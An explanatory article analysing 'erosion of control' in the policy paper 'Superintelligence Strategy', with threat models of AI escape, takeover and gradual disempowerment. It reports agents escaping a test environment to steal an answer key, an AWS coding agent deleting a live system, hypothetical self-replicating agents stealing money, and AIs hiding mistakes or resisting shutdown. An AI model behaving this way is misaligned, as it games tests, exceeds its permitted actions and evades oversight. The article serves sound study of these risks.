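# "Erosion of control": the gradual loss of human oversight in "Superintelligence Strategy"

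## What the paper means by erosion of control

Erosion of control is one way people could lose control of artificial intelligence. They would hand decisions over to it one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. This would happen without any machine seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up. The term comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on how states should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

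Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang posted "Superintelligence Strategy" on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They wrote a short version for general readers and a longer "expert version" for people who work on policy. On a podcast of the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, Hendrycks said they released the paper then because models trained to reason were improving quickly and the race between the United States and China had become much closer. He wanted officials to have "something lying around" when they began to ask what to do.

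"Superintelligence Strategy" treats AI as a matter of national security, much as earlier strategists treated nuclear and biological technology, which also had civilian and military uses. The threats it identifies are rival states, terrorists, and loss of control, meaning AI slipping from "meaningful human control". It proposes that states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and compete by adopting AI well.

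"Superintelligence Strategy" discusses erosion of control only briefly, in four paragraphs in section 3.3.1 of the expert version and a few scattered remarks elsewhere. Neither the abstract nor the executive summary uses the phrase. The executive summary instead describes a state that inadvertently loses control of its AI while hurrying to get ahead. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's own organisation, also leaves erosion out of its summary of the paper in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

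### Three routes

In section 3.3, Hendrycks and colleagues label three ways of losing control, and erosion is the "structural" one. Companies and militaries delegate to AI because doing so benefits them and because those who hold back fall behind. Their combined choices lead to the loss of control. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, an early and detailed review, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if anyone who does not use AI to the full becomes uncompetitive, people will soon hand over control voluntarily. He likened the idea to gradual disempowerment, a thesis that Jan Kulveit and co-authors had published that January.

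The "intentional" route needs only one person to release a capable AI agent (a program that acts on its own, for example online, to pursue a goal) without safeguards. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of ChaosGPT, a 2023 project in which an anonymous user gave an agent the goal of destroying humanity. It failed because the models of the time were too weak. A stronger agent might steal money, pay for computing power and copy itself from one data centre to another. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could reasonably undo this once the agent began gathering resources and replicating, because doing so might require shutting down networks on which the economy depends.

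The "accidental" route runs through what "Superintelligence Strategy" calls an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AIs designs the next. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, and that with one AI that did world-class research, it could run 100,000 copies, each working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. On those figures, the copies would do the work of ten million researchers, 50,000 times the original staff. Research would speed up by much less than that, since experiments need chips and time as well as ideas. But even a far smaller speed-up would leave human supervisors reading about decisions that the AIs had long since built upon. Hendrycks noted that the worry goes back to Alan Turing, and that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, by his count the three most cited AI researchers,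 all think people might lose control of such a process.

The labels in the first row of this table are the authors' own. The other rows draw out what their descriptions imply.

| | Erosion of control | Unleashed AI agent | Intelligence recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Structural | Intentional | Accidental |
| Who acts | Many companies, armies and officials, separately | One person or a small group | One AI project, in a company or a state |
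| How fast | Step by step, at the pace of adoption | Release takes moments; the spread depends on the agent's ability | Fast, perhaps too fast for people to follow |
| Does anyone intend the loss? | No; each intends only a single delegation | Yes, whoever releases the agent | No, though the developers may knowingly run the risk |
| Does the AI need aims of its own? | No | No; the person who releases it can supply the aim | In the worst cases, yes: a far stronger system pursues something its makers did not choose |
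| Is there a moment of loss? | No | Yes: the release, or the point after which nobody can recall the agent | Yes, though people may recognise it only afterwards |

Erosion of control differs from other losses of control because it consists of many small handovers, none of which looks like giving up control. These handovers can still happen quickly. If AI improves fast and competition is fierce, a firm might make in two years a series of delegations that would otherwise have taken it twenty.

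The labels are less precise than the table suggests. "Accidental" is too generous when a government starts a recursion believing that it may well lose control, and Mowshowitz points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* itself predicts that geopolitical rivalry will make states tolerate such odds. "Intentional" also fits badly when an agent gets out by itself. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and broke into an online library to steal an answer key. "Structural" fits best because it places the cause in the situation that the decision-makers share, and replacing any one of them with somebody wiser would change little.

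### Where the wording pulls against the idea

Hendrycks and colleagues open section 3.3 with the danger of losing control of "an AI system itself" and end it by warning of "one loss of control event". Both phrases suit a rogue agent or a runaway research project, where investigators could name the system and roughly date the loss. Under erosion, by contrast, a hospital's scheduling software, a bank's credit model and an army's logistics planner might each work exactly as its buyers wished and have a working off switch. People could still find that these systems together determine how the economy runs and that no one is in a position to change that. They would have lost control of the economy, or the state, and any date given for the loss would be more or less arbitrary.

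Mowshowitz's classification of AI dangers helps to explain the mismatch. He distinguishes harm that people do on purpose, harm by an AI that nobody intended, and harm from choices that are good locally but combine badly. He matches these to the paper's categories of terrorism, loss of control and strategic competition. By that scheme, erosion belongs under strategic competition, which causes it, but "Superintelligence Strategy" puts it under loss of control, which is its outcome. The placement matters because a national-security strategy works best against specific targets, such as data centres, chip shipments and laboratories, and erosion doesn't present one.

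Section 3.3 lists erosion as a route of its own. A more charitable reading, plausible but inconsistent with that list, is that erosion worsens the other two routes. A society that has already delegated most of its decisions will find it much harder to switch anything off when one system goes badly wrong, so erosion could help bring about the "event".

The other strain is between the argument for erosion, which doesn't require AI systems to seek control, and the statement in "Superintelligence Strategy" that automated systems "insidiously acquire" it. "Insidious" can mean only that people fail to notice a change, as when doctors speak of a disease with an insidious onset. But "acquire" has the AI systems as its subject, and together the two words suggest patient scheming. Even if every AI in the economy wanted nothing for itself and did exactly what its owner told it, the owners would still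 compete, each would still gain by delegating a little more, and human oversight would still erode.

If scheming AI caused the erosion of control, technical work on making models follow instructions would deal with it. But if the cause is people gradually delegating more to AI, that work could even speed erosion up, because people delegate more readily to a system they have good reason to trust. Hostile or self-interested AI would make erosion worse, since it could encourage dependence or hide its mistakes from the people meant to catch them. The argument is stronger without such AI, though, because it then rests on fewer assumptions about the goals of future systems.

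### Effective control and nominal oversight

"Superintelligence Strategy" distinguishes effective from nominal control only in passing, but the distinction explains how people could lose control of AI systems that they still own and can still switch off. The seventh answer in the paper's appendix of frequently asked questions calls for effective control, "not just nominal control". Section 3.3.1 does not use the word "nominal", though one would expect it there. Section 6.1, on military AI, comes close to the same distinction with the phrase "accept, accept, accept", which describes people giving approval by reflex. Mowshowitz reads the phrase "meaningful human control" similarly, writing that people have lost control if they have it nominally but cannot exercise it in practice.

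People have effective control over an AI system when they can in practice understand, refuse and reverse what it does without consequences they can't bear. Oversight is nominal when a person still has the formal authority to approve, veto or override the system's actions but cannot use it in practice.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how to tell the two apart in a given case, but a test can be reconstructed from their wording. The test is whether the people responsible for a decision that an AI system has made or recommended could understand it, refuse it and reverse it without excessive harm or expense. Supervisors who do not understand a decision can only guess whether to refuse it, and understanding it is not enough if they have no power to refuse. Reversal matters because many bad decisions look fine when they are made.

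The electricity grid shows why the test should not treat dependence alone as loss of control. No modern country could give up electricity without intolerable harm, yet people still seem to control the grid. Engineers understand why a substation tripped, operators can refuse to start a plant, and a utility can undo most of its decisions within hours or, for a new power line, years. The test should therefore apply to the decisions made within a system, not to the system's existence. People could lose control of the grid if an AI took over dispatching power and the human operators no longer knew how to do it.

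An aircraft's autopilot also passes the test, and more clearly. The pilots know broadly what it is trying to do, they can disconnect it by pressing a button, and on an ordinary day they can then fly by hand. But pilots can lose the ability to fly by hand even while they can still disconnect the autopilot. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew had full authority over the aircraft, but they were suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, and they stalled it and never recovered. A system can pass the test when an organisation installs it and fail ten years later simply because the people around it have stopped practising.

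A minister who relies on civil servants is a harder case, and one a sceptic would raise. Ministers sign papers they have not read, on subjects they could not explain, yet most people do not conclude that democracy has ended. Some of these ministers are only nominal overseers. But a minister does not need to understand every paper, as long as she can come to understand any paper she chooses. She can ask a second official, an outside expert or an economist the opposition trusts, and she can overrule the department without it ceasing to function. Journalists, courts and parliament also examine the same decisions. She can rely on other people's understanding because she can consult people who disagree with one another. A minister advised by an AI lacks this safeguard if her second opinion would come from another copy of the same model.

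The last case is a manager who approves every AI recommendation unread. Her oversight may be merely nominal, or she may have control that she isn't using. If she handles ten recommendations a day, knows the business and could easily say no, she has effective control, and a reprimand from her boss would get her to use it. A reprimand would change nothing if she handled two thousand a day, nobody in the firm could still do the analysis by hand, and a week's delay would lose the firm its main customer. She approves everything in both situations, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by counting approvals. It would be more informative to know when somebody last refused a recommendation and what the consequences were.

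Whether a cost is "bearable" also depends on who bears it. A firm that stopped following its AI's advice might go out of business while its rivals carried on. If all the firms stopped together, none would lose ground to another, and goods might only become somewhat more expensive. So each firm could fail the test on its own, even though the whole industry would pass it if its members could act together.

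## The argument, premise by premise

An argument for erosion has to explain why the firms in an industry would not simply give up AI together. In section 3.3.1 of "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data and one citation, to Hendrycks's own 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. They do not number their premises, but their account comes down to four:

1. Competition punishes those who do not delegate. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that do.
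2. Dependence reinforces itself. Once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up.
3. Entanglement makes withdrawal too costly. Essential services come to rely on AI, and people lose the skills to run them without it.
4. Militaries cannot opt out. A force without AI would lose to a force that had it.

From these they conclude that humans end up on the edge of their own economy, with effective control "in the hands of AIs".

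Competition starts the process, dependence keeps it going and entanglement makes it permanent. The military premise helps explain why governments don't step in. A government could remove the penalty for caution by ordering a whole industry to slow down at once, but it has a reason not to if it fears a rival's army.

### Competition

The first premise holds only if delegating to AI is profitable enough to decide which firms survive. Software is a good test case because programmers adopted AI early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The gain reached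 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that users can install) by 30%. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps did not grow.

The 30% is more fairly compared with 140% than with 180%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. The gap between 140% and 30% is still large.

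Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the people who review, test and ship the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, meaning that neither replaces the other at all well. In the formula economists commonly use for this, and giving the two equal weight, a stage's output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. If H then stays at 1 while A grows without limit, output rises only to 1.26. Unlimited free code would raise what that stage delivers by about a quarter. The equal weights are only an illustration, but other weights also produce a ceiling.

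On these figures, a cautious software firm would fall somewhat behind its competitors but could probably survive for years. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, cautious firms have even more time.

This is a serious objection, but the ceiling lasts only as long as people do the later stages. A firm with 2.4 times the commits but only 1.3 times the releases can see where work is piling up, and the obvious way to get the rest of the gain is to give the reviewing to AI too. The disappointing gains so far therefore also roughly indicate the pressure on human reviewers.

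Firms also act on what they expect AI to do for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Both companies did this in 2025, before Demirer and colleagues published. If enough executives believe that firms that hold back will fail, they will delegate to AI whether or not they are right.

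### Dependence

A firm can delegate more decisions to an AI system than its staff can check. Suppose two people review the decisions the system proposes. Together they have 960 minutes a day, and a proper check takes 10 minutes, so they can check 96 decisions a day.

| Decisions a day | Share the two can check properly | Time for each if they look at all of them | Reviewers needed to check all properly |
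|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100% | 10 min 40 s | 2 |
| 180 | 53% | 5 min 20 s | 4 |
| 360 | 27% | 2 min 40 s | 8 |
| 720 | 13% | 1 min 20 s | 15 |

At 720 decisions a day, the firm must hire 13 more reviewers, let the two it has skim, or have AI do the reviewing. Hiring cancels much of the saving that made the system attractive. Skimming makes the oversight nominal. AI review is probably the cheapest choice, but it also removes the limit on volume. The firm may soon be making 1,440 decisions a day and be unable to go back to human review.

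An auditor would reply that people can keep control of how a system generally behaves by checking a random sample of its decisions. If 5% of the 720 decisions are bad, a random sample of 96 will turn up about five of them, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Sampling does much less about rare disasters, since a single terrible decision among the 720 has only a 13% chance of landing in the sample. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such disaster from December 2025. A coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient way was to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. A firm can send its riskiest decisions to a person, but they have to be picked out first, and at high volumes another AI is likely to do that.

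He and colleagues studied a company that hired, skimmed and automated at the same time. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of this mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

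The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The median reviewer still commented on roughly three a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

Yet engineers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, and the company lost little by dropping it. He and colleagues are more cautious. Engineers reverse a change only when they notice a mistake and choose to undo it, so counting reversals misses many defects and doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out a slower decline. Even if quality held up, the company could have lost control, since code can run well while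 fewer people there can explain why. The study did not test what the engineers understood, so it can't show whether this happened.

The people doing the checking may also get worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation and applies it to AI agents, but reports no new experiment. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own task while approving the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating problems. After many approval requests, they stop reading them closely, which the literature calls approval fatigue. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with an answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing partly on 14 expert interviews, similarly found that as agents prove useful, operators review them less critically and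 unintentionally give them more authority.

Mitchell and colleagues think better design would help, such as interfaces that make people pause at important steps, or rotating reviewers before they tire. So the decline isn't inevitable. But these measures take time, and the firm adopted the agent to save time.

AI developers have probably taken this furthest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathers what the companies disclose about delegating their own research to AI agents. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, out of perhaps 50 to 100 million, and people review about 50 of those flagged. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions are sent for review. An incident that produced 5,000 flags would take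 Anthropic's reviewers about two years to clear at their usual rate, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

Those fractions somewhat overstate the neglect. They count only dedicated safety review, and the researcher who gave an agent its task may well check the result. Fifty records chosen by a good monitor are also far more useful to review than fifty chosen at random. It is unclear how well the combined system works, because the companies have published no test of how often the human reviewers catch what they should.

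Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve it. Pistillo and colleagues write in their summary that companies increasingly hand off high-level decisions such as safety assessments. The body of their report supports a weaker claim, because they acknowledge there that people still decide whether to take consequential steps such as releasing a model.

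The incentive to delegate those decisions too is clear. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human, so without the wait a session would finish about five times as fast.

### Entanglement

On 12 June 2026, the United States government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring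 access the next day.

Anthropic obeyed the government's order and nothing collapsed, which is evidence against the view that AI is already impossible to withdraw. But it is a weak test of the third premise, which concerns reliance on AI as a whole. Customers lost two models for less than three weeks, and those who could work with a different model could switch to Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, which the order did not affect. The ease of switching may even deepen reliance on AI, because a firm that can always change provider has less reason to keep a way of working without it.

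A proper test would remove all AI from an organisation that had relied on it for ten years, such as a bank, and see whether the staff could still run it. The result would depend on whether they had lost their skills, which is the other half of the premise. There is some direct evidence of skill loss from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

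The study was observational, so some other change, in the patients or the doctors' workload, could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, experienced doctors lost a worrying amount of skill very quickly. The study does not show that the loss is permanent, and doctors could presumably recover the skill with practice, much as pilots keep theirs up in simulators. Mitchell and colleagues raise the harder problem that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and once the older staff retire, nobody is left to teach it.

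### Militaries

The fourth premise needs more support. An army without AI might well lose to one that has it, but it doesn't follow that armies must let AI decide whom to attack. Commanders have strong reasons of their own to keep making those decisions, and rival states have shown some restraint. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

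Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this in section 6.1, where they blame the speed of events for the reflexive "accept, accept, accept". They think explicit human approval may matter more for severe or escalatory attacks, and do not ask for it in every minor engagement. They argue for this human backstop by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. In a "flash war", a small AI error could likewise set off rounds of retaliation before anyone had time to intervene.

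The best-known account of such approvals in practice is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts examine each target independently.

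Twenty seconds is a quarter of the time that the reviewers in the invented example had at 720 decisions a day. If the officers' account is accurate, oversight of these decisions to kill was nominal. But the case fits the fourth premise badly. By their account, the officers were under pressure from commanders who wanted more targets. Israel was not fighting an enemy with better AI, and no rival's speed forced its officers to hurry. This means that an arms-control agreement may not be enough to restore careful review, but also that an army can choose to slow down without necessarily losing the war.

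### From lost control to AI control

Even if all four premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion. They would show that most people can no longer refuse or reverse what AI systems do, but not that the AIs are in control, because the systems' owners might be, or nobody.

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives some reason to look at who owns the computing power. It says in section 6.4.2 that these owners could capture most of the gains if AI removes the remaining bottlenecks in the economy. Wealth alone would not put them in charge, but they could also turn the machines off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers at once because the Commerce Department told it to. Customers who had come to depend on those models had lost control of them to Anthropic and the Commerce Department, not to Claude.

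It is also possible that nobody would be in control. During the flash crash, no trader or trading program was steering the market. Prices fell because many programs were reacting to one another. An economy run by millions of AI agents for millions of owners could behave in the same way, with each agent doing a narrow job and none able to direct the whole. To hold control, the AIs would have to be able to coordinate and steer the economy towards some outcome. The four premises don't show that they could, and showing it would take a further argument about the aims of future systems. The premises alone support a more modest conclusion, that people could lose effective control of their economy without anything else gaining it.

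Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is. The "double-digit" risk in section 3.3.3 is the chance of losing control that officials might tolerate in a race towards an intelligence recursion, not an estimate of how likely that loss is. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%. But fierce competition would also make dependence and entanglement more likely, so the combined chance would probably be higher, still assuming 80% for each. The further step from the four premises to AIs holding control is also uncertain, which would lower the figure again.

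## How it compares with gradual disempowerment

People might also lose influence over society without losing control of any AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues), published in January 2025, a few weeks before "Superintelligence Strategy", argued that people could lose influence because the economy, culture and the state no longer depended on them. Mowshowitz called this idea similar to erosion, and it is, but a society could suffer either one without the other.

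### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as markets and governments mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
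4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest.
6. If several of them drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim contains the most original idea, implicit alignment. AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions too. An institution is implicitly aligned when it serves people because it needs them. They think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

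For example, a government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated, since its revenue falls if it neglects them. If most of its money came from taxes on AI companies' profits, neglecting its citizens would cost it little revenue. It might still hold elections and treat people well, but it would no longer need to. Similarly, even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might never refuse.

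Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception, having stayed thoroughly democratic through decades of enormous oil income. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but much weaker evidence that they could survive if the state needed its people for almost nothing.

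The outcome could be mild or terrible. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people's incomes grow by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they are 81% richer, but their share of the economy is about a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art has in some ways flourished with modern tools while they remain marginal in the states around them.

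In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. Someone who is 81% richer may reasonably ask why her share of the economy matters. One answer is that she would have little power to stop others from taking her new wealth.

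### How the two ideas differ

Both arguments begin with competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't, which is almost exactly the first premise of erosion of control. In both arguments, people lose control in small steps, without machines having to seize power, and could hardly get it back.

| | Erosion of control | Gradual disempowerment |
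|---|---|---|
| Where it happens | Commerce and the military | The economy, culture and states |
| Why people lose out | They depend on AI and forget how to manage without it | Nobody needs their work, so they have little to bargain with |
| What they lose | Control of AI systems | Influence over society |
| Feedback between institutions | Plays a small part | Carries much of the argument |
| Worst outcome | People become passengers in an economy they cannot manage | People cannot feed themselves and may die out |

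The table exaggerates the contrast a little. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to work too fast for people to oversee, and they describe politicians who hold power nominally while AI systems draft and carry out the laws. They add a cause of lost skills that "Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't mention, anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to read X-rays by the time she qualifies may never train as a radiologist, so a skill can start to disappear before anyone delegates the job. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise in section 6.4.2 that workers have leverage because they can withhold their labour, and that automation could remove that leverage. But they discuss this under political stability and do not connect it to erosion.

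Each argument has to explain why governments would not step in. In the erosion argument, governments hold back mainly because they fear a rival's army. Kulveit and colleagues mention that fear too, but they add that a government's attempt to help could make things worse. Suppose AI puts most people out of work and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would keep people out of poverty, but they would depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the tax. A reliable arms-control treaty would therefore remove one of the main reasons to expect erosion, but it would leave much of the case for gradual disempowerment intact.

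Most people could lose power even if human control of AI did not erode. In an imaginary country, AI does nearly all the work and a few thousand inspectors supervise it well. They understand what the systems do, refuse bad decisions, and could run the power stations by hand. Everyone else lives on a state allowance, and if the government cut it, going on strike would achieve little. The inspectors would still have plenty of leverage, so this is partly a case of power concentrated in a few people.

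In the other country, people still influence society but have lost control of the systems that run it. Citizens own the AI companies through their pensions, do work the economy still needs, and vote in elections that change policy. When they ask for more hospitals, they get them. But nobody can tell why the AI that runs the banks lends to one firm and not another, and nobody could take over from it without causing a crash.

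Their position may not last. If the AI began lending in a way that voters hated, they could elect a government to stop it and find that no government could. They would then be unable to influence an outcome that mattered to them, which is how Kulveit and colleagues define disempowerment. Erosion could therefore become disempowerment even among rich people who can vote.

Labour's share of national income roughly indicates how much the economy still needs people's work. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% of American GDP for over a century.

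A lasting fall would fit their thesis but not prove it, since profits can rise for reasons other than AI. Rising wages would not refute it either, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything.

Labour's share is also a weak indicator of erosion. The software firm that He and colleagues studied had more human reviewers than before, but they looked at a smaller fraction of its code.

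### A shared source

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, although their idea resembles it. For the claim that competition forces firms to rely on AI, they cite Hendrycks's 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and echo its wording. Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that companies and countries that "resist or barter with these trends" would lose out, and in the 2025 paper he and his coauthors wrote that firms must align with market pressures "rather than barter with them". Kulveit and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as related work, so it may account for some of the resemblance.

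Hendrycks argued that natural selection works on any population, with or without genes, that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks concluded that selection would favour "selfish" AIs, meaning AIs that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and will sometimes make more money for its owner.

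His most useful example for erosion concerns two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so tightly built into daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. Firms will more often remove the easy one. The Price equation, which Hendrycks invokes, describes how fast such a trait spreads. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, it reduces to

Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here p is the share of systems with the trait, z is 1 for a system that has it and 0 for one that doesn't, w is a system's chance of surviving the year, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose 10% of the AI systems in use are hard to remove. Each year firms scrap 10% of those and 30% of the others, and replace them with copies of the survivors. The covariance is 0.018 and the average survival rate is 0.72, so the hard-to-remove share rises by 2.5 percentage points in the first year. It reaches 58% after ten years without any firm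 wanting to be stuck with its systems or any AI trying to avoid removal.

The numbers are invented, and buyers can select for the opposite trait. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and a firm that has struggled to remove one AI system may insist that the next one be easy to remove. Hendrycks answers that competition will override such preferences. He may be right, but then his evolutionary argument assumes fierce competition, so it gives little support to the premise for which "Superintelligence Strategy" cites it.

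He does describe how developers moved from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand. This is a fair example of AI developers giving up control to compete, though it doesn't show that a bank or a shipping company would have to do the same.

Hendrycks's account of entanglement also changed. In 2023 he expected especially savvy AI agents to work their way into power grids and financial systems, where people would find it hard to deactivate them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, repeats the evolutionary argument and warns that AIs could become irreversibly embedded in society. By 2025 his account had people embedding the AIs for convenience and profit, and it no longer included selfish AIs.

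### Related terms and a narrower definition

The closest earlier description of erosion may be the 2023 one by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote. In it, companies automate to act faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that has no commercial reason to protect people. This adds a pressure that the four premises leave out, because a firm that keeps its human managers could lose its suppliers and customers as well as its lead over rivals.

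Enfeeblement is the loss of skill and independence that comes from letting machines do things for us, so it covers only the lost skills in erosion. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's broader idea of "accumulative" risk is that many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until some shock brings it down. Erosion could be complete without such a collapse, even while the economy was running smoothly.

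"Passive" loss of control is closer to erosion of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, takes the term from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and active when an AI system undermines it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own definition of loss of control fits only the active kind. It describes a state in which an AI system "diverges from authorized constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. An obedient system doesn't meet this definition, however little anyone understands it. Their seven proposed warning signs are all things an AI system might do or become, such as scheming, deceiving people, resisting shutdown or drifting from its intended behaviour. None concerns whether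 the operators could still do the work themselves or have recently refused a recommendation. If obedient systems ran an entire economy that nobody could understand, the report's scale would classify this as level 0, normal operation.

Yet the same report quotes the three routes from "Superintelligence Strategy", including dependence on automation. It also distinguishes losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI, in which people gradually give up their power to decide. Its example is the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, while the system developed in ways that nobody fully controlled. So the omission is probably practical, because analysts can monitor a model for signs of deception more easily than they can track a society's loss of skills such as running its banks.

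### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance from society. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in creative industries. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, because their laws and institutions differ.

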